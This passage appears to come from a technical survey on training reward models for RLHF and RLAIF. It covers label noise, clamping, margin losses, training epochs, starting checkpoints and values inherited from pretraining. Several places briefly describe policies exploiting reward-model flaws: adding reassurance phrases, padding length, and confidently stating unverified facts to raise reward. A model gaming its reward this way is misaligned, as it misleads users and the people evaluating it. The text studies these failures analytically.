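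This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that, without clamping, their policies learned to give more extreme responses. Even with their final recipe, some policies trained for too long scolded users or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. If a little reassurance usually distinguishes the preferred answer from the other, training on hard labels keeps increasing the reward for reassurance, and the policy adds more of it.

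Clamping removes the distinction between slight and strong preferences, since labels of 0.65 and 0.95 both become 0.60. It also changes the balance of a mixed dataset. Bai and colleagues clamped only the AI labels for harmlessness, while people supplied the helpfulness labels. If the human labels were hard, clamping also reduced the weight of harmlessness relative to helpfulness, which may account for part of the improvement. A developer with a few hundred human-checked pairs could instead divide the judge's log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), by a constant chosen so that its confidence matches how often it is right. That would lower the judge's confidence but keep the differences between pairs.

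### Random errors in the labels

Some labels are wrong, and the consequences depend on whether the errors follow a pattern. Take the simplest kind first, in which each label flips with probability e regardless of the answers. If the first answer should win with probability p, the dataset will show it winning with probability

$$p'=(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p)=e+(1-2e)\,p$$

If e is below 0.5, p′ is above 0.5 whenever p is, so the better answer still scores higher. But the gap between the scores shrinks, large gaps shrink most, and more data does not restore the original gaps. With 20% of labels flipped, a probability of 0.60 becomes 0.56 and its gap falls from 0.41 to 0.24, while a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.79 and its gap falls from 4.60 to 1.35.

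Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset by swapping the labels of up to half of its 160,800 training pairs. The reward models were a DeBERTa network with 86 million weights and Gemma 2 with two billion. With 10% of the labels swapped, DeBERTa's held-out accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Its average score gap was far more sensitive and halved at about 16%. Gemma's gap halved at about 33%, although under the formula an exact fit at that rate would shrink a modest gap to roughly a third. One pass through the data probably doesn't produce the exact fit that the formula assumes.

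The models changed in other ways while their accuracy stayed stable. With 30% of the labels swapped, the smaller model disagreed with its cleanly trained counterpart on 20% of test pairs, and the correlation between its scores and answer length rose from 0.16 to 0.29. When the labels carry less information about quality, an easy cue such as length apparently has more influence. Wu also used the damaged models for best-of-N selection from up to 64 answers. With half the labels swapped, the chosen answers were no better than random picks, even though the model's scores for them rose steadily as N grew. A developer should therefore track the average gap and the correlation with length on a fixed set of pairs, as well as accuracy.

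Errors do more harm on close pairs, which is also where AI judges err most. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the smaller model reversed 40% of its test preferences, compared with 23% when Wu swapped the 30% with the largest gaps. This test exaggerates the problem, because it reversed every close pair, and a judge that guessed would get half of them right. Soft labels limit the damage. If a judge gives 0.45 instead of 0.55, the target gap moves by 0.40, but a flipped hard label pushes the scores the wrong way without limit.

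When e exceeds one half, 1 − 2e is negative and the reward model learns the preferences backwards. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained three reward models on flipped labels. The models scored 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1 on the paper's benchmark, where random scoring gets about 25%. A model that had learned nothing would not score as low as 6.1. Mistakes on this scale also happen by accident. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI ratings, affected which answer counted as preferred in nearly half the examples, and that people found it only months after release, by inspecting the data by hand.

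If the flip rate is known, a developer can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the correction for DPO, whose loss has the same form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)-e\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2e}$$

Here y_w is the answer labelled as better and y_l is the other one. On average, the correction cancels the contribution of the flipped labels, which restores the score gaps that noise has shrunk. It is equivalent to replacing the hard label 1 with (1 − e)/(1 − 2e), which is 1.33 when e is 0.2. Clamping instead lowers the hard label to 0.60, the value expected if 40% of labels were flipped, and keeps the gaps small so that the policy does not respond too strongly to them. With a label above 1, the loss on a single pair falls without limit as the gap widens, so the correction needs some constraint on the scores as well as a good estimate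 of e.

A judge's errors may depend on position. For example, it may miss the better answer more often when that answer comes second. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that, for a model that scores a pair by the difference between the two answers' rewards, unequal rates of flipped labels are equivalent to a single equal rate. If the better answer is equally likely to appear in either place, position bias therefore acts like random noise, which shrinks the gaps between rewards but doesn't create false preferences.

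### Systematic errors in the labels

A bias towards some property of the answers is a different matter. Write ℓ for an answer's length and r for its true quality, and let the judge's log-odds rise by b for each extra unit of length:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=r(y_1)-r(y_2)+b(\ell_1-\ell_2)=\big[r(y_1)+b\,\ell_1\big]-\big[r(y_2)+b\,\ell_2\big]$$

The right-hand side is again a difference between two scores, so a reward model equal to r + bℓ fits these labels perfectly and reaches the lowest possible loss. The training curve therefore doesn't show that length has become part of the reward. If b is 0.5 per hundred words, and a short answer should win with probability 0.70 against one that is 200 words longer, the length bonus of 1.0 outweighs the quality gap of 0.85, and the judge picks the longer answer 54% of the time.

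More labels from the same judge only make the estimate of b more precise. Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal the bias either if the judge also labelled the held-out pairs, because those labels share it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues the same about human annotators, whose judgement can shift in the same direction when they work under similar conditions.

Human labels can carry a length bias too. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation experiment, the SFT model's summaries averaged 132 characters. Reinforcement learning raised this to 164 with AI labels and 161 with human labels. People preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the SFT model 71% of the time, or 59% after a statistical correction for length. Some of that difference may not be bias, because longer summaries may be better if they cover more of the post.

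A developer could add a separate length term to the model during training and drop it afterwards, leaving only r. But good answers are often longer, and the developer can't tell from the judge's labels alone how much of the length effect to keep. The padded answers described earlier can help, since they vary length without adding content. Without them, the developer has to estimate the amount from human labels.

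### Margins, graded labels and rankings

Several variants of the loss use more information than the plain verdict. Annotators often record how much better one answer is, and an AI judge can do the same. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, compared four ways of using such grades:

- A margin replaces d with d − m in the loss, so a strongly preferred answer needs a larger lead. The developers of Llama 2 tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0.
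- Scaling multiplies the loss by 3, 2 or 1, so that strong preferences have more influence.
- A table of soft labels assigns each grade a probability, such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 or 0.65.
- Learned thresholds divide the range of possible gaps into bands, one for each grade. Training adjusts the thresholds along with the network, so nobody has to decide in advance how large a gap "slightly better" implies.

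They trained three models on each of two human-labelled datasets with seven grades. The table below shows average accuracy, in percent, on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. For the thresholds, it shows their strongest version, which treats "better" and "worse" symmetrically.

| Dataset | Starting model | Margin | Scaling | Soft-label table | Learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
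| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral 7B | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | Zephyr 7B | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | Mistral 7B | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3 | Zephyr 7B | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |

Learned thresholds came first in three rows and scaling in two. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also uses scaling, citing earlier evidence that it beats both the plain loss and the loss with a margin. The best loss changes with the starting model.

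Soft labels, with probabilities taken from a table filled in by hand, did worst in four of the six rows. Nothing ensured that an answer graded 0.75 would win 75% of the time. The result seems to contradict *Constitutional AI*, but it is a reason to avoid invented probabilities and is little evidence about those read from a calibrated judge.

The thresholds also made errors fewer and smaller. Using Llama and HelpSteer2, Afsharrad and colleagues counted 282 errors on RewardBench with the thresholds and 433 with the plain loss. The average size of a wrong gap fell from 3.83 to 0.50, and none exceeded 2.5, while the plain loss produced some as large as 20. Part of the reduction in gap size is probably due to the overall scale of the scores. Training ran for eight epochs (passes through the data), long enough for hard labels to push scores very far apart, while the threshold method includes a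 penalty that keeps the thresholds small. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that without this penalty, a model that fits every grade correctly can always lower its loss by scaling up all its scores and thresholds.

They also tested noisy grades. Replacing a quarter of the labels at random did no visible harm, and the model still learned something useful with half of them replaced. Their "systematic noise" moved each label by one grade, and the thresholds absorbed almost all of it. Thresholds can't remove a different kind of bias, such as one that favours long answers, because they change only how a gap maps to a grade.

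*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) adapts the margin to each pair instead of fixing it by grade.

If a labeller ranks several answers to one prompt, the simplest method splits the ranking into pairs, so four answers give six pairs. Another method treats the ranking as a series of choices, in which the best answer is chosen from all of them, the second from those that remain, and so on. The probability of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of these choices, which reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula when there are only two answers. Pairs from one ranking aren't independent, because a single misjudged answer affects every pair it appears in. InstructGPT's developers collected rankings of four to nine answers and found that shuffling the resulting pairs through the dataset caused overfitting within one epoch, so they kept all the pairs from a prompt in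 the same batch.

The last group of methods acts on the representation φ. A contrastive term on the hidden states (the network's internal representations) trains the network to move preferred and rejected answers further apart in φ, as well as separating their scores. Regularisation limits how much preference training disturbs φ, for example by having the network continue to predict text while it learns to score. Zhong and colleagues cite 2024 work by Yang and colleagues in which regularising the hidden states helped reward models generalise to unfamiliar data. Regularisation may also preserve values that the starting checkpoint had, as a later section discusses. Neither method corrects the labels, so if the judge favoured long answers, a contrastive term could separate long answers from short ones more sharply.

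### Learning rate and number of epochs

The usual advice is to train a reward model for only one epoch, because a second pass can make it memorise the labels. Malik and colleagues tested this while training 120 reward models, trying one to three epochs and three learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights. The table shows average scores on RewardBench 2. The Tulu data consists mostly of GPT-4o's verdicts, and the Skywork data is a curated set of 80,000 pairs from existing datasets.

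| Starting model and data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Skywork data | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Tulu data | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

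At the two lower learning rates, a second epoch raised the score by 0.3 to 3.5 points, and a third gave no further gain. At the highest rate, each extra epoch lowered the score. A second epoch is worth trying if the learning rate is low, but the gain may be too small to justify doubling the training compute.

Other developers have used different settings. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a 72B reward model trained on human preferences at a learning rate of 0.000002, for which one epoch worked better than longer training. Huang and colleagues trained for one epoch at 0.000003 with 64 pairs per batch. Lee and colleagues trained at 0.00001 until the training loss and accuracy levelled off, which took two to three epochs. The runs used different models, optimisers and batch sizes, so a learning rate from one may not suit another.

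Hard labels may explain part of the harm from long training. Once the model has fitted the easy pairs, the largest remaining gradients come from the pairs it gets wrong, and in another epoch it can memorise any labelling errors among them. With soft labels, the gradient disappears when the reward gap reaches its target, so extra epochs should do less harm. The RewardBench 2 runs used hard labels, so they can't test this.

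The differences in the table also had much less effect on the trained policy than on the benchmark score. Malik and colleagues ran reinforcement learning against several of these reward models, always starting from the Tulu SFT model. The reward model trained for three epochs at the highest learning rate scored only 49.8 on RewardBench 2, but the policy trained with it averaged 60.2 on nine tasks. A policy trained with a reward model that scored 60.0 averaged 60.1. Best-of-N selection was more sensitive. At the highest learning rate, training for three epochs instead of one lowered the average score of the selected answers from 51.5 to 48.0.

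## Choosing the reward model's starting checkpoint

In the RewardBench 2 experiments, starting from a different checkpoint with the same training data changed the score by as much as 8.4 points. A second epoch raised it by at most 3.5 points at the two lower learning rates. Training adjusts every weight in the network, but preference labels contain very little information. A hard label picks one of two answers, so it supplies at most one bit, and all 271,409 labels in the Tulu mix supply at most 34 kilobytes. That may be enough to pick out which of the network's existing distinctions matter, but it is far too little to teach the network mathematics or history, so that knowledge has to come from the checkpoint.

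### From language model to reward model

When a developer turns a language model into a reward model, the new scoring layer is the only part with no existing weights to copy, so its weights start as random numbers. Huang and colleagues draw them from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√(*D* + 1), where *D* is the number of dimensions in φ. For 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.016. If the entries of φ are each about 1 in size, so are the untrained scores, which are unrelated to quality.

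The new layer and the copied weights then train together. The gradient that reaches the representation of the first answer is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\phi(x,y_1)}=\big(\sigma(d)-q\big)\,\eta$$

Because η starts out random, the earliest updates push the representation in an arbitrary direction. Updates become useful only once η begins to separate good answers from bad ones. This is one reason to keep the learning rate low, since large early steps could damage the features that made the checkpoint worth copying.

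Developers normally attach the scoring layer, or head, to the network's last layer, but an earlier layer may work better. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) tested linear heads on models that process both images and text, leaving the copied weights unchanged. A head on an earlier layer beat a head on the last layer at every model size and on all three benchmarks. On one benchmark, training the whole network matched this head only in models with at least 8 billion weights. The earlier layer probably works better because the last layer mainly prepares the choice of the next token, which isn't what a reward model needs. Whether the same holds for text-only reward models is an open question, but a developer could test it with little compute because such a head has only a few thousand weights to train.

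After training, Huang and colleagues shift all the scores so that human-written reference summaries average zero, which only makes the numbers easier to read.

### The candidates

A pretrained base model has had no fine-tuning that could distort its representation, but it has had little training on conversations between a user and an assistant. The SFT model has been trained on such conversations, and it is usually already available because the policy starts from it. Malik and colleagues describe it as the standard starting point for a project's first reward model.

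Once a round of preference training or reinforcement learning has improved the policy, a developer can start the next reward model from the improved policy's weights. The developer can also start from another company's instruction-tuned model, which may have had far more post-training than the developer could afford.

A reward model is harder to use in reinforcement learning when it starts from a different model family than the policy. Two families usually split text into tokens differently, so the program has to turn the policy's tokens back into text and split it again before the reward model can score it. Malik and colleagues found this complicated enough that they ran reinforcement learning only with reward models that shared the policy's tokeniser. A checkpoint from another family also brings preferences that its developer trained into it, which the next section covers.

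*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second generation of open models, gives a different reason for starting the reward model from a checkpoint close to the policy. Meta started its reward models from chat model checkpoints so that they would have the same knowledge as the chat model. The report argues that a mismatch in knowledge between the two could otherwise favour hallucinations, meaning made-up statements presented as fact.

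The report doesn't explain the mechanism, but an example suggests a possible one. Suppose a user asks when two countries signed a minor treaty, and the policy sometimes gives the right year and sometimes a wrong one. If the reward model's starting checkpoint doesn't contain the date, its representations of the two answers don't reflect which one is true. The reward model then gives both about the same score, and it may give a lower score to an answer that admits doubt. In that case, the policy can raise its reward by confidently stating any year.

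This argument only requires the reward model to contain at least the knowledge that the policy contains. Meta's choice meets that requirement, but so would a larger or more knowledgeable model from elsewhere. A reward model that contained more facts than the policy could give low scores to confident errors that the policy can't detect.

AI labels add a third model, the judge that produces them. A large judge may prefer an answer because its date is correct, while the small reward model trained on that label cannot distinguish correct dates from incorrect ones. Such labels then act as noise in training, or teach the reward model to favor some other feature that happens to accompany correct answers. The gap between what the judge and the reward model could distinguish was probably wide for Lee and colleagues, whose extra-small reward models mostly learned from a much larger judge.

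OpenAI's experience suggests that a knowledge gap between policy and reward model does less harm than the Llama 2 argument implies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes a single reward model with 6 billion weights that OpenAI used for policies of every size, up to 175 billion. The largest policy must have held many facts that the reward model lacked. Reward models with 175 billion weights could reach a lower validation loss, but their training was less stable and running them took far more compute. In preliminary experiments, the smaller reward models led to equally strong policies. The appendix gives no figures for this, and a general comparison of policies could miss an increase in made-up facts.

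The paper's main text describes the reward model as starting from the SFT model, but according to the same appendix, the final reward model started from a 6B GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on nine public datasets, mostly reading-comprehension and question-answering tests. This choice was "mostly for historical reasons", and the appendix reports that starting from plain GPT-3 or the SFT model gave similar results, though it again gives no figures. The SFT model may not have differed much from plain GPT-3, since the SFT data contained only 12,725 training prompts.

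### A direct test with AI labels

Lee and colleagues tested two starts for their summarisation reward models. One was PaLM 2 XS itself, and the other was the SFT model, which is PaLM 2 XS after one epoch of training on Reddit posts and their summaries. They trained a reward model from each start on AI labels and on human labels, and measured held-out accuracy against human preferences in all four cases:

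| Starting checkpoint | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 73.0% | 79.3% |
| SFT model | 74.2% | 78.7% |
| Change from using the SFT model | +1.2 | −0.6 |

Whether these changes are more than noise depends partly on the number of held-out pairs. Suppose that switching the starting checkpoint changes which response the reward model scores higher on 15% of the pairs. A common threshold for statistical significance is a difference of twice its standard error. Reaching it would take about 4,200 pairs for the 1.2-point gain and about 17,000 for the 0.6-point loss.

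Training is also partly random. Huang and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes on the same human summary preferences, with four random seeds each. Across seeds, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, so the difference between two single runs would have one of about 0.3 to 0.6. The loss with human labels could therefore easily be due to chance, but the gain with AI labels is probably too large for that. This comparison is rough because Huang and colleagues used a different family of models and trained for a single epoch.

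If the two changes are real, nobody knows why they have opposite signs. The SFT model may have already learned from human-written summaries what people include in a summary. That could make up for some of the judge's mistakes, but it would add little when the labels came from people. Lee and colleagues didn't test this or any other explanation.

Switching the judge from PaLM 2 L to PaLM 2 XS lowered the reward model's accuracy from 74.2% to 66.4%, more than six times the change from switching the starting checkpoint. For this task, a developer with limited time would have gained more from improving the labels than from changing the checkpoint.

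For summarisation, Lee and colleagues started each reward model from the checkpoint that worked better for its kind of label, which was the SFT model for AI labels (RLAIF) and PaLM 2 XS for human labels (RLHF). Their comparison of AI and human feedback on summaries therefore changes both the labels and the starting checkpoint. Their main conclusion, that people like the two policies about equally, doesn't depend on this difference. It also held for helpful dialogue, where both reward models started from the same instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS.

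### Starting checkpoints in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues made a broader comparison. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six groups, with one correct answer and three wrong ones for most prompts:

- Factuality (475 prompts) tests whether the reward model can spot false statements.
- Precise instructions (160) have constraints such as answering without the letter "u".
- Mathematics (183) ranges from school geometry to university calculus.
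- Safety (450) tests whether the reward model prefers the appropriate choice between complying and refusing.
- Focus (495) includes wrong answers that respond to a slightly different question.
- Ties (102) has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one correct answer to another.

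The overall score is the unweighted average of the six group scores. The table shows the best reward model trained from each starting checkpoint on the combined Tulu and Skywork data. DPO and RL are the stages after SFT in the Tulu recipe, and Instruct refers to the finished assistants released by Meta and Alibaba.

| Prompt group | Llama 3.1 8B base | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu 3 8B DPO | Tulu 3 8B RL | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen 2.5 7B base | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct |
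|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 72.0 | 73.3 | 75.2 | 76.4 | 74.3 | 69.9 | 74.7 |
| Precise instructions | 36.2 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 40.0 | 44.4 | 36.2 | 44.4 |
| Mathematics | 61.2 | 57.9 | 62.8 | 61.7 | 61.7 | 68.3 | 71.6 |
| Safety | 82.7 | 89.8 | 86.0 | 86.4 | 89.6 | 83.1 | 79.8 |
| Focus | 83.2 | 88.9 | 85.5 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| Ties | 54.1 | 60.6 | 64.0 | 62.8 | 76.4 | 71.1 | 87.6 |
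| Average | 64.9 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 68.7 | 72.8 | 68.2 | 73.3 |

The first five checkpoints all come from the same Llama base model, so differences among them come from post-training. Every post-trained version was a better starting point than the base model, and Meta's Instruct version was the best by about four points. Reward models trained from the three Tulu stages had nearly identical average scores. Two reward models that both started from Llama Instruct, with the same data, learning rate and number of epochs, scored 72.9 and 71.9, so a gap of half a point is too small to show that one checkpoint is better than another.

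These results are more consistent with the older ones than they seem. InstructGPT's SFT stage was small and Lee and colleagues' was narrow, and neither made much difference to the reward model. General post-training on the scale of Llama Instruct made a large difference. The amount and kind of training a checkpoint has had may matter more than whether its developer calls it an SFT or an RL model.

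The Ties group strongly affects the averages even though it has the fewest prompts. It accounts for nearly half of Llama Instruct's lead over the Llama base model. Excluding it puts Llama Instruct ahead of Qwen Instruct, 72.1 to 70.4, reversing their order. A developer whose prompts seldom have several equally good answers may want to ignore this group.

#### Skills that carry over

Mathematics is the clearest example of a skill that carries over from the checkpoint to the reward model. Qwen models are strong at mathematics, and the reward model trained from Qwen 7B Instruct scored 71.6, higher than the 69.9 scored by the one trained from the much larger Llama 70B Instruct. Most of the advantage was present after pretraining, since the Qwen base model led the Llama base model by seven points.

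Further training can reduce such an advantage. When trained on the Tulu data alone, the reward model from Qwen Instruct scored 70.5 in mathematics after one epoch, 64.5 after two and 61.2 after three. The reward model from Tulu SFT started lower and stayed between 60 and 62. The Qwen-based model's average over all six groups hardly changed, because other skills improved. The mathematics scores come from only 183 prompts and each has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the fall may be smaller than it looks. Still, a developer who picks a checkpoint for a particular skill should track that skill separately during training.

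The evidence on safety is weaker. With the combined data, the safety score fell from 89.8 for the SFT start to 86.0 for DPO and 86.4 for RL, and Malik and colleagues point out that this matches changes in the Tulu models themselves. But the score didn't fall with either dataset alone. The SFT, DPO and RL starts scored 81.1, 81.3 and 81.8 with the Tulu data, and 88.0, 90.4 and 89.3 with the Skywork data. If the later Tulu training stages had removed something a reward model needs to judge safety, the score should have fallen with all three datasets.

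#### Results with AI labels alone

The Tulu data alone are closer than the combined data to what an RLAIF developer would have:

| Starting checkpoint | Tulu data (judged by GPT-4o) | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
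| Tulu 3 70B SFT | 66.2 | Not tested | 72.2 |

With AI labels alone, Llama Instruct was the only starting checkpoint that stood out among the small models. It beat the Tulu SFT model with almost nine times as many weights. Qwen Instruct, which came first with the combined data, was no better here than Tulu SFT. The best starting checkpoint therefore depends on the labels, so a ranking from one dataset may not hold for another. Malik and colleagues used the combined data for every reward model they trained from a base model, so their experiments don't show how much post-training helps with AI labels alone.

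Each row shows the best of several runs, which favours starting checkpoints that had more runs. Tulu SFT probably had an advantage because most of the early tuning used it, but it still did worse than Llama Instruct. The benchmark takes its answers from 20 models, which limits how much a reward model could benefit from favouring text by the model it started from.

The starting checkpoint also mattered in *REAL* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train a different kind of scorer, an AI judge that writes out a numerical score. The method worked from a base model, but starting from a high-quality SFT checkpoint gave better results.

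Most developers would do well to compare the candidates themselves by training a reward model from each on the same labels, with at least two random seeds, and testing the results skill by skill on human-labelled pairs. A high score doesn't guarantee a good policy, though. In Malik and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, reward models trained from Llama Instruct produced worse policies than lower-scoring ones from the policy's own lineage, as a later section explains.

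### Pretraining made for reward models

The candidates so far were trained mainly to write text. Some developers add a training stage that prepares a checkpoint for scoring before they train it on their target preference pairs. The simplest way is to train it on a very large number of ordinary preference pairs. WorldPM is a 72B Qwen model further trained on about 15 million such pairs, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* tries it as a starting checkpoint alongside Qwen Instruct models from 7B to 72B. *GRAM-R²* (2025) needs fewer labels because it has a generative reward model label new data and then trains the model on those labels. This makes the training set easy to expand but could reinforce the model's mistakes.

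Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, do without preference labels at this stage. Their method, POLAR, trains the network to tell whether two answers came from the same model. The idea comes from the formula for the policy that maximises the reinforcement learning objective. Rearranged, with π* as that best policy, the formula gives the reward as

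$$r(x,y)=\tau\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\tau\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The rest measures how much more probable an answer is under the desired policy than under the original one. A network that can distinguish between policies should therefore have learned much of what a reward model needs, even before anyone has chosen the desired policy.

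For each prompt, one model from a large pool writes two answers, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and a different model writes a third, *b*. The network reads the prompt together with two answers at a time and gives the pair a single score. Training uses the familiar contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,a_1,a_2)-r(x,a_1,b)\big)$$

The loss is low when a pair of answers by the same model scores higher than a pair by different models. The program tracks which model wrote each answer, so the labels cost nothing and contain no errors. Dou and colleagues started from pretrained InternLM2.5 models and trained them this way for one epoch, producing reward models with 1.8 billion and 7 billion weights. In smaller trial runs, each tenfold increase in the number of weights lowered the validation loss by about 9%.

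A second stage trains the network on human preferences. One model writes three answers to a prompt, and annotators rank them. The best answer becomes the reference, and the network learns to score the second-best answer above the worst when it compares each with that reference. After training, the reward model still needs a reference answer for every prompt. People or a strong language model can write these answers, and using a language model would make the method a form of AI feedback.

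Dou and colleagues report large gains in accuracy over earlier reward models, for example from 54.8% to 81.0% on science and technology questions. Much of that gain probably doesn't come from the new pretraining, because versions that skipped it were competitive on preference tests. The difference between versions with and without the new pretraining appeared in reinforcement learning. The table shows the average score of an 8B InternLM3 policy on 20 benchmarks after training with each reward model. The policy scored 56.5 before training.

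| Size of reward model | POLAR | Without the new pretraining | Without the new pretraining or reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8B | 62.6 | 59.5 | 57.6 |
| 7B | 63.2 | 60.8 | 59.7 |

The new pretraining added about 3.2 points for the small reward model and 2.4 for the larger one, while reference answers added 1.9 and 1.0. A developer with good reference answers but no budget for extra pretraining would therefore still get part of the benefit.

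A reward model that learns to recognise authors may score authorship instead of quality. In one experiment in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, each training pair set a human-written image caption against one written by the policy, and the reward head learned to tell human captions from model captions. On a benchmark where models had written both answers, the feature it had learned tended to favour the worse one. POLAR's second stage should reduce this risk, because one model writes all three answers, so authorship can't explain the ranking. But the score still measures closeness to a reference, so an answer that copies the reference's style could be rated higher than its quality warrants.

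## Values and preferences inherited from the starting checkpoint

A reward model inherits its starting checkpoint's leanings as well as its skills. The contrastive loss corrects a leaning only if some preference pair tests it. If no pair in the dataset depends on whether freedom matters more than friendship, the loss is the same whichever one the reward model scores higher, so the starting model's ranking can remain after training. Held-out accuracy rarely reveals this, because the held-out pairs usually come from the same collection and leave out the same questions.

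### One-word answers from ten public reward models

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such leanings with a method called exhaustive token search. The reward model scores every token in the vocabulary as an answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", which gives a complete ranking of one-token answers. In an earlier study with this method, a reward model built on Gemma, Google's family of open models, scored variants of "Love" highest. One built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

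To measure the difference, Christian and colleagues used a psychology dictionary that categorizes words as agency or communion. Agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", concern a person's own goals, while communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships. They scored these words with ten leading public reward models, six built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2. They used 54 wordings of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

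The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than the Gemma-based models did as answers to "the best thing". For "the worst thing", the pattern reversed. This reversal is evidence against a preference for familiar words, since a reward model with that preference would rank them highly for both questions.

The effect size was 0.40 to 0.43, measured as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a value drawn from the higher group exceeds one drawn from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap heavily. The contrast is clearer among the ten highest-scoring tokens, which on average included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based ones. Llama-based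 models therefore favour agency only compared with Gemma-based ones.

A second dictionary, of moral words, gave less consistent results. For "the best thing", Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. For "the worst thing", only the difference for care reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect a general tendency to score certain words highly more than they reflect moral values.

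The ten models differ in size and training method as well as family, so this comparison alone can't show that the starting checkpoint caused the split. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion weights, while no Llama-based model has more than eight billion, and several developers trained the models with different methods.

### The same split before preference training

If the leaning comes from the checkpoint, it should be visible before anyone trains a reward model. Christian and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B the same questions and ranked the dictionary's nouns by the log-probability each model assigned them. Agency words again ranked higher for Llama and communion words for Gemma, and the pattern reversed for "the worst thing". The pretrained versions of both models showed the same pattern, so it predates instruction tuning.

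The researchers then compared the two language models directly. As in the formula behind POLAR, the log-ratio of two models' probabilities can serve as a reward that would turn one model into the other. The raw ratio exaggerates differences between very rare tokens. If one model gives a nonsense token a probability of 10⁻⁹ and the other gives it 10⁻¹², the log-ratio is 6.9, although neither would ever write it. Christian and colleagues therefore weight the ratio by the token's average probability:

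$$s(y)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

Here *p* is the token's probability under Gemma and *q* its probability under Llama. To test the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and all ten received the highest scores. For the original models, "Freedom" scored highest of the 85,517 shared tokens and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a Markdown symbol.

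"Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with size. This extends the finding to larger models, but it is weaker evidence than the training experiment. It isn't independent evidence, because the score is computed from the same kind of log-probabilities, and with only two families, there was an even chance that the language models and the reward models would show the same preference by accident.

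### Same preference data, different starting models

Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs, settings and Bradley-Terry loss. They trained each model for two passes through the data, saved the weights every 1,000 steps, and repeated the token search on each saved version.

With about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four saved versions, which covered about the first third of training, and then stabilised without closing. As expected, the Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy".

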